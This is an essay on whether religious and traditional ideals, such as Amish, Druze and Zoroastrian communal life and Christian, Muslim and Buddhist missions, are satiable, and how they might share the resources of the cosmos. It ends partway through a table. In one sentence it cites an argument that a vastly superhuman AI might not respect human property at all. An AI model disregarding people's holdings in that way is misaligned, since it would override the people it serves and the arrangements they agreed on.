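# Satiable communal ideals and universal missions: how religious and traditional values would share cosmic resources

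## Satiable ideals, universal missions and the resources of the cosmos

Religious and traditional ideals concern how people should live and what should become of the world. Some are ideals of a community that lives faithfully in its own way, and a modest amount of land, labor and peace can satisfy them. Others require believers to reach, convert, save or renew every place or every being. Both kinds have long coexisted on Earth. There is now a small literature on how people with different views of the good might share the resources of the cosmos in the far future.

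Suppose two communities are each offered a tenth of everything that ships from Earth could ever reach. The valley people want a valley with fields, a river and a house of worship, where they can keep their calendar of fasts and feasts and raise grandchildren who will carry on this way of life. They might accept a second valley in case of flood, and perhaps the star that lights their valley, so that nobody else can interfere with it, but they have no use for the rest. The heralds have a message that they believe every mind should hear, and they count each mind that dies without hearing it as a loss. They start building ships, and they ask about the other eight tenths before the last ship leaves.

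### How much there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter, energy and room in the part of the universe that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that leaves Earth today will never get past a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. (He rounds the number of galaxies from 17.5 billion because their density is uncertain.) The observable universe holds about twenty times as many galaxies.

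This is an upper limit, and the usable amount may be far smaller. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter. About 98 percent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. The calculation also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant across space and time. These corrections could take away most of what the heralds hoped for, but would make no noticeable difference to the valley people.

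Of the 20 billion galaxies we could still reach, about three are lost every year. Waiting a million years would therefore lose only about 0.02 percent of them, which leaves time to argue about who gets what. Missionaries could set out for any of these galaxies, but by Ord's figures only about 2 billion are near enough for a traveler to arrive and still send word home. Earth would never learn whether anyone in the others had listened.

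No ship can yet carry people to the nearest star, and discussion of dividing galaxies comes mostly from writers who expect advanced artificial intelligence to change that. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suppose that machines far more capable than people could perfect self-replicating spacecraft within some years. They cite a lower count of reachable stars, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, but estimate that these could still support about 10³⁵ human lives. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use therefore lie outside the solar system, which *How to Make the Future Better* gives as one reason to care about how space is governed.

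People already disagree about how to divide the cosmos. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, has an epilogue in which some people buy other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes forbidding such sales, or leaving the more distant regions for later generations to assign. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, treats the right mix of democracy, markets and AI advice as an open question. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is absurd to trust a vastly superhuman AI to respect human property at all. That objection may be right, in which case no community will own any part of the cosmos. Imagining the division is still useful because it makes people quantify what they want, which believers seldom have occasion to do.

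### Three curves

Returns to resources are how much better an outcome becomes, by the lights of some ideal, with each further unit of resources. Put resources along the bottom of a graph and goodness, as the ideal's own adherents judge it, up the side. Write *r* for the number of stars a community controls. Three simple curves mark out the possibilities:

- *v(r)* = the smaller of *r* and 1. The curve climbs until the community has one star and then runs flat.
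- *v(r)* = log(1 + *r*). The curve rises forever but ever more slowly; once *r* is large, each doubling adds about the same amount.
- *v(r)* = *r*. The curve is a straight line.

We can measure how far apart these are by comparing the fraction of the greatest possible value that each holding would secure, assuming a total of 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range.

| Holding | Ceiling at one star | Slow flattening | Straight line |
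|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 100% | 1.4% | one part in 10²² |
| One average galaxy | 100% | 53% | one part in 20 billion |
| Half of everything | 100% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ideal is *satiable* if a fairly small amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. Its *satiation point* is the amount beyond which more resources add nothing or almost nothing. In the table, this amount is a single star. An ideal is *linear* if doubling the resources always makes the outcome twice as good. The valley people's ideal is satiable, and the heralds' ideal is linear on one reading of their message.

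The middle column shows that these are not the only two possibilities. A logarithmic ideal has no ceiling, yet a single galaxy provides more than half the value of having all the resources. Even that result depends on where the curve starts to bend. If resources are counted in galaxies instead of stars, the same formula gives one galaxy only 3 percent. Knowing that an ideal has diminishing returns therefore settles little without knowing the scale at which they set in.

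In an essay from *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) and Fin Moorhouse sort moral views by curves of this sort. They note that a ceiling may be so high that no civilization could come near it, which makes the curve practically straight over the range that matters, so a satiable ideal needs a low ceiling. They also consider a curve that bends upward, so that each unit adds more value than the last. They find this view very implausible because anyone who held it would accept a high risk of human extinction for the chance of settling space slightly faster. Some religious ideals may come closer to that shape than secular ones do. For example, if a mission counts as unfinished while one soul remains outside the faith, reaching the last soul matters more than reaching the millionth.

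The vertical axis also needs a definition, because holiness cannot be measured directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse define it using expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, which infers the value of an outcome from the gambles a person would accept in its place. Heralds with a linear ideal who held half of everything would be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin for all or nothing. The valley people, once their valley is safe, would not risk it for any prize. Most people tend to be similarly cautious in ordinary life. Bostrom and colleagues observe that they would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a one-in-ten chance of power over ten. Some believers will refuse to gamble with sacred things at all, or will say that fidelity is a duty and has no quantity. They would still accept a curve that shows whether more resources would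 help them to be faithful.

A wish can look modest and still be linear, so that each added unit of resources is worth as much as the last. The critic of *AI 2040* notes that extra mansions soon lose their charm, whereas years of life may scale almost in proportion to the energy that sustains them. Valley people who want grandchildren, and are content to make way for them, stay satiable. If they wanted to live as long as physics allows, they would compete with the heralds for resources. It would also be a mistake to assume from the start that people's values are linear. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and, to keep the argument simple, value what they make there linearly. Valley people who owned such a galaxy would give it back.

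The vocabulary of satiation owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a minute fraction of a very large economy could satisfy it, whereas an insatiable value can always use more. They argue that growing wealth makes it possible to satisfy resource-satiable values even when support for them is weak. A poor state achieves little by giving 0.1 percent of its income to foreign aid, but a state could be so rich that the same share would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether that state gives 1 percent or 10 matters far less than whether it gives anything at all. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, and they count community goods among the things it could fund. The valley is an obvious candidate, but a tiny share would leave an insatiable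 value almost entirely unsatisfied. The argument holds only if the value has no direct opponents and competes with others only for resources, so wealth alone will not prevent conflict if the heralds insist on the valley's children.

### Müller's missionary and non-missionary religions

An older classification seems at first to draw the same line. In a lecture on missions at Westminster Abbey on December 3, 1873, the Oxford philologist Max Müller divided the great religions into missionary and non-missionary ones. He classed Judaism, Brahmanism (roughly, orthodox Hinduism) and Zoroastrianism as non-missionary, and Buddhism, Islam and Christianity as missionary because they had sought to spread their teaching from the beginning. He did not pretend to be neutral, and thought the missionary faiths were alive and the others "dying or dead." He argued that ancient Jews treated their religion as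 a privilege and received converts as strangers, and that Brahmans punished outsiders who came close enough to overhear their prayers. Buddhists, by contrast, had chosen missionaries at a council in the third century BC and sent them as far as Kashmir and Ceylon, and Christians had their founder's command to "teach all nations."

Müller's labels no longer fit whole religions well. Old Order Amish communities are Christian but seek few converts, while the Hare Krishna movement has sought converts to a form of Hindu devotion around the world. It is safer to classify strands within traditions. But even a perfect version of Müller's list would not separate satiable ideals from insatiable ones, because he classified faiths by whether they seek converts, and whether an ideal is satiable depends on how much would be enough to fulfil it.

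Müller's own material shows that a missionary religion can have a satiable goal. Economists of the day had objected that each convert cost £200 and that evangelizing the world would take more than 200,000 years at the current pace. Müller called the sum totally erroneous, since converts go on to make more converts. Neither side doubted that the task could be finished. A mission to teach all nations, read literally, needs one planet and a finite number of teachers, and further galaxies add nothing to it once every nation has heard. By contrast, a hypothetical lineage that admits no outsiders could still fill 20 billion galaxies if it held that each additional descendant who sings the ancestral hymns is as great a good as the one before.

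### Amount, scope and means

How much an ideal needs, whom it concerns, and how its holders may pursue it are separate questions. The curves deal with the first. A *communal ideal* concerns a particular community's own faithful practice, while a *universal mission* concerns every place or every being, including those outside the community that holds it. An ideal can have a wide scope without its holders seeking converts. Müller's Parsi, the Zoroastrian of India, believes in the final victory of truth and light but wants no converts.

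Wide scope does not imply a large demand for resources either. Suppose that the valley people also want nobody anywhere to work on their holy day. That is a preference about others' lives, meaning a wish about how people outside one's own community live, believe or worship. Satisfying it takes up no room, and giving the valley people more galaxies would not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse find something similar in moral views that cap the value of good things but count bad things separately. On a natural way of modeling such views, a future falls short of mostly great if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad ends, the equivalent of one star in a universe of 10²² stars.

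Believers may pursue a universal mission by praying, setting an example, preaching, paying, legislating or conquering. The philosopher Robert Nozick sorted utopians into three kinds, partly by whether they would force their pattern on others or only argue for it. Müller contrasted the compulsion of the Koran with the invitation of Buddhism. Many Muslims would reject that contrast, and Müller himself quoted a passage that leaves the believer, when others turn away, with no task except to deliver the message. The difference matters in practice for the families in the valley. If the heralds may only deliver a message at the gate, the families can listen or go back to their fields, but heralds with permission to compel will enter the valley, even if their message and number of ships are the same.

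## Communal ideals and how much they need

The valley people would give back a galaxy because nothing in it would help them keep their fasts or raise their grandchildren. Their ideal concerns only their own practice. To test whether an ideal is communal in this sense, imagine two worlds in which the community lives exactly the same life, with the same members, worship and safety. The worlds differ only in what distant strangers do and believe. Someone with a purely communal ideal would consider the two worlds equally good, while someone with a universal mission might consider one of them a catastrophe.

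The test applies to each ideal separately, since most people hold more than one. The Amish, a German-speaking Christian people of rural North America who travel by horse and buggy, have traditionally focused on their own communities, but they are also active in relief and charity work, according to Amish America's *Do Amish do mission work?* An Amish carpenter who rebuilds a stranger's house after a flood cares which of the two worlds is real, but the same carpenter's wish for a faithful church at home is still a communal ideal.

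Communal ideals usually require enough members, a place to live or worship, some separation from outsiders, and continuity from one generation to the next. Score each of these from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the community has as much as its practice can use. As a first approximation, the ideal does only as well as its worst-supplied part:

*v* = the smallest of *m* (members), *p* (place), *s* (separation) and *c* (continuity).

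This is crude, since a community that runs short of farmland can often find other work. But unlike a single curve, it shows that extra cosmic resources mostly raise *p*. Giving 20 billion galaxies to a community that is losing its children would not help it, because its *c* would still be low.

### Members and land

The Old Order Amish, the traditional majority among the Amish, have a fairly exact idea of how many members are enough, because they hold church in their houses, workshops and barns. Each congregation, or district, has 20 to 40 households that take turns hosting every other Sunday, according to the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, in *Organization*. Long and Moore (2014), in *Amish Church District Fissioning and Watershed Boundaries among Holmes County, Ohio, Amish*, mapped nearly 30 district divisions in one township and interviewed five elders about them. At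 about 40 to 45 families, the hosts run out of room and the district has to divide. Amish America's *When An Amish Church Divides* gives the limit as 120 to 150 people. The value of extra members to a single district therefore rises, levels off and then falls, since a district that grows past the limit may no longer fit in its members' buildings.

When the elders divide a district, they try to give each side a similar number of families and of working farmers, keep neighborhoods together, and run the line along a ridge or river that everyone will recognize. Both new districts keep the existing *Ordnung*, the rules of conduct. Even so, a split can weaken ties between neighbors. One resident, Mary Raber, told Long and Moore that after her district divided in 1986, her family and the nearest farm family across the ridge gradually stopped climbing it to see each other.

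A single district is probably too small to last on its own, because its young people need somebody to marry. Districts with similar rules form affiliations, of which there are more than forty. Members of an affiliation often intermarry, and their ministers preach at one another's services. A handful of districts within visiting distance, or several hundred people, may be enough to sustain this way of life, though the number would be higher for a community with no contact with others like it.

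The Flat Ridge Amish district covered about 18 square miles in 1946. The seven districts that have since grown out of the same original church average about 1.5 square miles each. Over roughly 80 years, the share of Amish households in the area that farm full time fell by about 85 percent, yet Long and Moore found that the Amish there still thought of themselves as a rural people. If all 3,285 Amish districts in North America were as compact, they would cover about 4,900 square miles, roughly the area of Connecticut, though they would still need neighbors to buy their furniture. Amish demand for land clearly has a satiation point, and it is lower than an Amish farmer in 1946 would have guessed.

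In some traditions, which land a community has matters far more than how much. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, argued in *God Is Red* (1973) that American Indian religions are about places, whereas Christianity is mainly about events in time. On this account, a people has its ceremonies because of what happened at a certain mountain or river, and has no reason to press them on peoples who live elsewhere. Such an ideal has a very low satiation point, since one mountain may be enough. But no other mountain can replace it, and even a galaxy would not compensate for its loss. Two peoples may also hold the same mountain sacred. The Amish can move, and have settled in 33 states, three Canadian provinces and Bolivia. A people with the kind of religion Deloria describes could send its young people to another star, but they would leave their holy place behind.

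### Separation and continuity

In chapter 80 of Laozi's *Tao Te Ching* (or *Daodejing*), a ruler describes a little state that stays separate without needing empty space around it, because its people do not want to leave and the neighbors leave them alone. The people have boats, carriages and weapons but no occasion to use them. They keep records with knotted cords and enjoy their coarse food. The next state is so close that they can hear its "fowls and dogs," but they grow old and die without ever going there.

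The chapter is harder to classify than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the little state as the book's ideal polity, but also notes that scholars have read the book as mysticism, as a philosophy of life and as advice to rulers. An old commentary attributed to Heshang Gong takes the opening line to mean that a sage who rules a large country should treat it as if it were small. On that reading, the number of people hardly matters, and conquering a second country would bring the ruler no closer to the ideal. The speaker also says "I would make the people" live this way. The ideal is communal if the people themselves want to stay at home, but if only the ruler wants them to, it starts to look like a preference about others' lives.

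The Druze, a religious community of about one million people who live mostly in Syria, Lebanon and Israel, achieve separation in another way. They began with a mission. According to Swayd (2005), in *Druze*, Hamza ibn Ali, the main authority behind the community's teachings, received permission to preach in Cairo in 1017 and sent missionaries in every direction with a covenant for converts to sign. The Druze closed their faith to converts in 1043 and have kept it closed since. They explain this by their belief that a soul passes at death into a new human body, so everyone now alive had a chance to join when the missionaries first preached, according to Ungvarsky (2024), in *Druze*. Historians suspect that politics also played a part, and *Reconstructing Druze population history* suggests that hostile attention from local governments may have forced the leaders to stop. By the Druze account,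 though, their universal mission reached its satiation point nearly a thousand years ago, and their remaining religious ideals are communal.

Druze villages are close to other people's villages, and believers have often worshiped outwardly as Muslims or Christians when it was safer. Rules about who belongs separate them from their neighbors. ONE Magazine's *Religious minorities in the Middle East* reports that the Druze neither accept converts nor recognize conversions to other faiths, and strictly forbid marriage with outsiders. Some marry out anyway, especially in the United States, though it can lead to ostracism. This kind of separation takes up almost no room, but it depends on members keeping the rules and outsiders respecting them.

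A community that must protect itself from outsiders who do not respect it may always need more resources. If the heralds had warships, the valley people's one star might not be enough, because however many ships the valley people built, the heralds could build more. How much a communal ideal needs therefore depends partly on the neighbors, and staying separate from neighbors who keep their promises takes almost no resources.

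Continuity has a natural maximum, which a community reaches when all of its children stay. The Amish come fairly close. About 85 percent of people born Amish stay, the demographer Cory Anderson said in an interview with Penn State, and the share who leave seems to have fallen lately. In records on more than 263,000 Amish people, Anderson and colleagues found only 154 who had joined from outside over the past 70 or 80 years. The Amish do not turn outsiders away, but newcomers have to learn a whole way of life.

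### Strands within one tradition

Zoroastrians, who follow the ancient Iranian prophet Zoroaster, lack continuity more than any other part of the communal ideal. Their small communities are shrinking, more of them marry outsiders, and they have argued for generations over whether to admit converts. Pargol Saati described the dispute in 1993 in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *CONVERSION vii. To the Zoroastrian faith in the modern period*. The dispute is a good test of the definition because both sides cite the same scriptures, above all the Gathas, the hymns attributed to Zoroaster.

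Reformers quote a verse in which Zoroaster asks for words "by which I might convert all the living." They add that another verse names a non-Iranian family among his followers, so his message cannot have been for one nation only. Traditionalists answer with the creed, in which the believer says "I am a Mazda worshiper" before saying "I am a Zoroastrian." They take this to mean that Zoroaster's people already worshiped Mazda, the Zoroastrian God, and that he came to purify their religion. In their view, the faith is tied to descent, and only the child of Zoroastrian parents can properly join it.

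The two sides also disagree about history. Those who favor active missions point to the Persian king Xerxes, who boasted of destroying a sanctuary of demons and worshiping Ahuramazda there. Traditionalists reply that the early dynasties generally tolerated other religions, and that later forced conversions were mostly political. Since the 18th century the councils of the Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, have generally admitted only the children of Parsi parents. Saati suggests that the caste system encouraged this restriction, and that the community's prosperous welfare funds gave outsiders a worldly motive to join.

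Among Zoroastrians, traditionalists and many liberal reformers have communal ideals, and only the reformers who want to go out and persuade people have a universal mission. Strict traditionalists reject even Zoroastrians who marry out, while some moderates would admit spouses and the children of mixed marriages. Liberal reformers would accept anyone who freely chooses the faith, but many of them dislike the idea of seeking converts. If no outsider ever asked to join, a liberal who only wants to allow converts would not think that anything had gone wrong in the outside world, so this ideal is still communal, though it would admit more people. Religion News Service's *Zoroastrians, Divided Over Conversion, Face a Shrinking Future* calls Zoroastrianism "a faith that forbids converts" but also reports that Zoroastrians disagree about whether it does.

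The Amish had a similar argument, which ended with one side leaving. *The Amish "Mission Movement" and the Reformulation of Amish Identity* (Nolt, 2001) traces it partly to Russell Maniaci, a machinist from Sicily who had lost faith in the Catholic Church. In 1936 Maniaci read in a Detroit newspaper about Amish farmers who had moved away from oil-rich land to avoid becoming wealthy. He wrote to them, and a bishop's humble reply impressed him so much that he joined the Mennonites, a closely related church. He was disappointed to learn that the Amish had little interest in evangelizing people like him. In 1950 he organized a mission conference on an Amish farm in Iowa. It drew 100 to 175 people a day, and at least 32 pledged their lives to missionary service.

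The movement soon had a magazine, a nursing home in Arkansas and a mission school for Ojibway people in Ontario. But its work repeatedly conflicted with the need for separation. A couple it supported in Mississippi worked with a Mennonite congregation that had much looser rules, and they went home because nobody could say which church they answered to. The director of the nursing home needed a car. By the early 1960s most of the activists had moved toward the Mennonites or the Beachy Amish, who drive cars, and many of those who stayed became more firmly separatist. Christianity Today's *Growth of Evangelicals Has Some Amish Leaders Worried* (2007) describes a similar conflict in Pennsylvania that year, when leaders banned large prayer meetings as dozens of families considered joining other churches. One evangelical complained of "just having your little community rules and regulations." The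 communal strand may persist among the Old Order Amish partly because people who want a universal mission tend to leave.

### The argument for satiability

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. A communal ideal is fully satisfied when the community's own practice is fully faithful.
2. Faithful practice requires enough members, a place, separation and continuity, and little else that costs resources.
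3. For each of these there is an amount beyond which more does not make the practice more faithful.
4. Together, these amounts are a minute part of cosmic resources.

It follows that communal ideals are satiable. The fourth premise is the easiest to check. If each of the 421,200 Amish continuously used ten kilowatts of power, together they would need about one part in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's output. Ten kilowatts is about the American average for all forms of energy, and surely more than the Amish want.

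The second and third premises can fail. A community might believe that its god deserves an ever larger temple, so no amount of stone would be enough. A community with hostile neighbors may never have enough protection. The first premise rules out anyone who also wants as many faithful people as possible, though it looks like a mere definition. Three objections challenge these premises.

#### Large families

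The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 421,200 Amish in North America as of June 2026 and reports that their number doubles about every 20 years. Anderson found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average. A population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow any fixed amount of space.

The time this takes is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(*N* / 421,200) for a final population of *N*. Recent growth has been a little slower than the round figure of 20 years implies. Growth since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, and growth over the last year alone implies about 28. The table assumes 10 billion people per star and 10²² reachable stars.

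| Room to fill | Doublings | At 20 years each | At 28 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, with 10 billion people | 14.5 | 290 years | 410 years |
| 100 billion stars, about one large galaxy | 51.1 | 1,020 years | 1,430 years |
| Every star within reach | 87.6 | 1,750 years | 2,450 years |

No ship could keep up with this growth. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, a hundred times as long as the Amish would need to fill it. Near the Sun there is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. If the Amish sent out ships today at the speed of light and doubled every 20 years, then after about 750 years they would outgrow all the stars those ships had reached. With ships at a tenth of that speed, this would happen after about 515 years.

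The growth therefore has to stop within some centuries, however much of the cosmos the Amish own. Doubling their share would let it continue for one more doubling time, or 20 years. Even if ships could arrive instantly, owning everything within reach instead of a single galaxy would gain them only about 730 years.

The growth of the Amish population does not show that the Amish ideal is insatiable, because a practice can have effects that the ideal behind it does not value. The Amish generally forbid birth control, especially as a way to limit family size. This rule governs how married people should live, and even a couple who cannot have children can follow it fully. Combined with good health and children who stay in the church, the rule makes the population grow, but it does not imply that a church of two million is more faithful than one of four hundred thousand.

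A community with satiable ideals still needs more land as it grows, because every child needs a home and a district with room in it. In a negotiation today, the Amish would be content with part of Ohio, but in three centuries they might ask for a planet. Amish families may become smaller before then. Long and Moore found that couples who married in 1960 had an average of 7.0 children, while those who married in 1990 had 5.4. Over that period, farmland grew scarce and more families took up other work. Long and Moore interpret the decline as a trend toward deliberately smaller families. The evidence is thin, with only 11 couples for 1960, and 5.4 children is still enough for rapid growth. Anderson says nobody yet has a rigorous model of why Amish families have stayed large while others shrank.

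The Druze show that a closed community does not have to grow like this. Druze women in Israel have 2.02 children on average, according to *The development of the status of Druze women in the 21st century*, which is about enough to replace their parents. Only some communal ideals involve having large families. If a community has such an ideal and will not change, the ideal is satiable at any given date, but the amount needed to satisfy it keeps rising.

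#### The wish to last for ever

A community of fixed size still uses energy every year, so twice the fuel would let it last about twice as long. If each further century of faithful life is as good as the last, the ideal is linear in resources even though the community never grows.

One star, however, could supply a small community for a very long time. The Sun has about five billion years left. If today's Amish could store all the energy it will give off in that time and use it at ten kilowatts each, it would last them more than 10²⁶ years. This is only an illustration, since no known technology could store that much energy and the store would probably leak. No finite amount of fuel lasts for ever, so a community that counts anything less as failure gains nothing from owning more stars.

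Most people who want their way of life to continue probably want to hand on what they received and have their children do the same, rather than make it last as long as possible or literally forever. Each generation can do that completely, whether a hundred more follow or a million. Believers who expect God to end the present world need only enough resources to last until then. But a believer who thinks every extra generation adds an equal amount of good has a linear ideal, and it would be wrong to use the example of the Amish to talk that person out of it.

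#### Two faithful communities instead of one

The Amish founded 43 new settlements in North America during the past year. According to the Young Center, they start settlements to find affordable farmland, suitable work, rural isolation, a better climate or a friendlier government, to live near relatives, and sometimes to get away from a church quarrel. The list does not include a belief that having more faithful communities is better in itself. Existing districts divide for a practical reason too, when they have too many members to meet in one barn. In each case, people form the new community so that they can live properly in it, which does not require them to value a larger number of communities.

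A community may also have good reason to want a second settlement as insurance, but each further settlement adds less protection. If each had a one in ten chance of perishing in a given century, independently of the rest, the chance of losing all of them would be one in a hundred with two settlements and one in ten billion with ten, so an eleventh would add almost no protection. Settlements around different stars would guard against disasters that could strike a whole planet, and a few dozen of them would still take up a trivial share of the cosmos.

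Some people, however, value the number of people living their way of life for its own sake. They may think a life of prayer and honest work is so good that there should be as many such lives as possible, or they may value their own culture in proportion to how much of it there is, as one of Forethought's models assumes. If they care only about their own community and its offshoots, their ideal is still communal in scope, since it does not concern what strangers do. But it is not satiable, and they will want as many galaxies as the heralds do.

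## Missions that claim every being

How many galaxies the heralds want depends on what they mean by reaching every mind. They could have any of four goals:

1. Every being has heard the message.
2. Every being has had a fair chance to accept it.
3. Every being accepts it.
4. Every being is saved or freed.

Heralds who can travel far enough can achieve the first goal, and perhaps the second, on their own. The third also depends on the listeners. Many believers think the fourth depends on God, or on what each being does over many lives. Some expect it to include beings who never heard the message.

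Heralds can also keep score in different ways. If there are *N* beings and the heralds have succeeded with *k* of them, the value might be:

- the share, *k*/*N*, which has a ceiling of 1
- the number, *k*, which has no ceiling
- minus the number missed, −(*N* − *k*), which can never rise above zero
- all or nothing, which is 1 if *k* = *N* and 0 otherwise

One hypothetical choice is between a world of 10 billion people who have all heard the message and a world of a trillion people, 90 percent of whom have.

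| Score | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 100% | 90% |
| Number | 10 billion | 900 billion |
| Minus the number missed | 0 | −100 billion |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 |

Only heralds who want as many people as possible to hear the message would choose the large world. Only they have a reason to fill an empty galaxy with people who could hear it. Heralds who care only about how many people never hear the message would be just as content with an empty universe, which suggests that few real missionaries think that way.

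A ceiling suits the first two goals, because someone who has heard and understood gains little from hearing again. Missionaries who want acceptance often count converts, in which case the value is proportional to the number of converts. The hope that everyone will be saved comes closest to all or nothing. In the parable of the lost sheep, the shepherd leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one, because having 99 percent of the flock is not enough for him.

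### What Christian missions ask for

At the end of Matthew's Gospel, the risen Jesus tells eleven disciples to make disciples of all nations, to baptize them, and to teach them to observe everything he has commanded. Christians call this the Great Commission. A disciple is someone who has accepted the message, so it is not enough for people to hear it. But the Greek word *ethnē* can mean nations, peoples or Gentiles, and some readers think a living church among each people would be enough, even if most individuals stayed outside it. The command also widens an earlier one in chapter 10, where Jesus sent the disciples only to "the lost sheep of the house of Israel" and told them to keep away from Gentiles and Samaritans.

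In Matthew 24:14, Jesus predicts that the gospel will be preached to the whole world, as a testimony to all nations, before the end comes. People can hear a testimony without converting, so this verse fits the first goal. Some interpreters think the early Christians had done this by the year 70, in the world they knew. They point to Colossians, which describes the gospel as already proclaimed to every creature under heaven. Others think the task is unfinished. When the English Baptist William Carey called for foreign missions in 1792, he had to argue against Protestants who believed that the apostles had completed the Great Commission. Like the Druze, they thought a universal mission had reached its satiation point long ago. Carey answered that if the command to teach all nations had expired with the apostles, so had the command to baptize, which his opponents still obeyed.

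Later missionaries tried to define exactly what would count as finishing the work. By 1900 the Student Volunteer Movement had supplied more than two thousand missionaries, and many of its members had adopted the watchword "The evangelization of the world in this generation." In *The evangelization of the world in this generation*, John R. Mott (1900) took this to mean giving everyone then alive an adequate opportunity to know Christ and become his disciple. He did not expect everyone to accept, and thought missionaries were responsible for their own fidelity rather than for the results. Mott's aim is the second goal, which is harder than the first. He agreed with the German scholar Gustav Warneck that people can reject the gospel only if they have understood it, so a missionary might have to repeat the message often and teach patiently for years.

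Robert Wilder, another leader of the movement, gave the task an almost legal end point. In a definition quoted by Christianity Today, missionaries were to present the gospel so that responsibility for what happened next would pass from the church to each hearer. Each generation of Christians would still have to repeat the task for the people alive in its own time. Mott also saw preaching as a means to the larger aim of "enthroning Christ" in every part of human life, which he expected to take centuries.

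Evangelical Protestants still combine these goals. *The Lausanne Covenant* (1974) defined evangelism as proclaiming Christ "with a view to persuading people" to come to him. Its goal was for every person to have the opportunity "to hear, to understand, and to receive" the good news. The extracts in Mission Frontiers (1989) also include the third goal, as a hope rather than a task, in their longing for the day when every knee will bow to Christ. The Lausanne Movement, which promotes the covenant, does not expect everyone to respond, but insists that every people group must have the opportunity to hear. A mission to every people group can finish long before a mission to every person. Under a stricter pledge from 2000, in Christianity Today, all persons should be able to hear in a language they understand, near where they live, so one powerful radio transmitter on Earth would not be enough.

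To explain why a good God would leave anyone waiting for a missionary, the philosopher Perry Hendricks argues in part that God lets some people lack belief through no resistance of their own so that believers can bear responsibility. *Is theism compatible with pointless non-resistant non-belief?* (Blanton, 2025) examines this argument. If Hendricks is right, believers may be responsible for bringing the message to a planet that has never heard it, and they cannot simply leave that to God.

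Christians disagree most about the fourth goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* sorts their views into three main kinds. Followers of Augustine hold that God has chosen to save only some people. On this view, more ships would not change the number saved, although many who believe this still preach energetically, because God commanded it or because they think he works through preachers. Others hold that God wants to save everyone but will not override anyone's freedom. If they are right, more ships might save more people. Universalists hold that God will eventually save everyone. If so, the heralds can bring the news sooner but cannot change the final result.

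*Defending damnation* (2025) argues that universalists must give up classical theism, the traditional account of God as perfect, unchanging and dependent on nothing. The philosopher Michael Rea argues that people who merely hope that universalism is true should either believe it or stop hoping, since for all they know God's perfect will is that it be false. Vicens defends the hope in *Hopeful universalism and the desires of the heart* (2026). Someone can therefore long for the salvation of every being without thinking that having another galaxy would help bring it about.

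### Islam, Buddhism and Judaism

Muslims call their mission *da'wa*, an Arabic word for invitation. In the Quran, God tells Muhammad to invite people to God's way with wisdom and good counsel (16:125), and another verse reads "There is no compulsion in religion" (2:256). Traditional accounts connect the second verse with families in Medina whose children had grown up among a Jewish tribe and wanted to leave with it. Some classical jurists thought later verses about fighting had replaced it, or that it protected only Jews, Christians and a few others. Many modern scholars read it as a general rule. On that reading, Muslims have done what they owe the listener once they have delivered the message clearly.

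The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, held that God excuses people who have never heard of Muhammad and people who have heard only lies about him. On this view, a missionary who garbles the message has not given listeners a fair chance to accept it. But if God excuses everyone who has not truly heard the message, the inhabitants of a planet without missionaries are in no danger, and the first good sermon there creates the risk that someone will refuse the message and be to blame for it. Missionaries who accept this need another reason to go, such as obedience or the belief that knowing God is good in itself.

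Mahayana Buddhists admire the bodhisattva, someone who resolves to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings. In a vow common in East Asia, practitioners promise to save all living beings, though they are numberless. Many Buddhists take this vow as an expression of a boundless attitude rather than a plan to be completed. Read as a plan, it would seem to set an all-or-nothing goal that nobody could reach, because infinitely many beings would remain after any finite number had been freed. Tibetan teachers compare bodhisattvas to a king who gains power first and then helps his subjects, a boatman who crosses together with his passengers, and a shepherd who reaches safety only after all his sheep.

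Buddhists have also disagreed about whether every being can be freed. One East Asian school held that some beings lack the capacity for it, while most others insisted that all have it. On a common Mahayana view, streams of consciousness have no beginning, so each birth is another life for a being that already existed. Filling a galaxy with children would then not increase the number of beings to free, though it would affect where those beings live and whether they encounter the teaching.

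Jewish tradition makes a universal claim without asking anyone to convert. The rabbis of the Talmud taught that seven laws bind all descendants of Noah, which means everyone. One requires courts of justice. The others forbid idolatry, blasphemy, murder, theft, certain sexual relationships, and eating flesh torn from a living animal. Rabbi Joshua taught that righteous Gentiles have a share in the world to come, so on his view the fourth goal does not require the third.

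In the 12th century, Maimonides wrote that Jews must not force the Torah on Gentiles, but that God had told Moses to compel everyone to accept the seven laws. Other authorities recognize no such general duty, and Jews seldom had the power to carry it out. From the 1980s, Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson urged his Chabad Hasidic followers to teach the laws by persuasion. The wish that Gentiles keep these laws is a preference about how others live, and satisfying it requires little space. A planet with honest courts would already satisfy part of it, even if no Jews had ever been there.

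### One preacher per million people

Suppose the heralds want one preacher for every million people, and each preacher uses the same amount of resources as anyone else. With 10 billion people per star and 10²² reachable stars, as before, they would need:

| Where people live | People | Preachers | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | one millionth |
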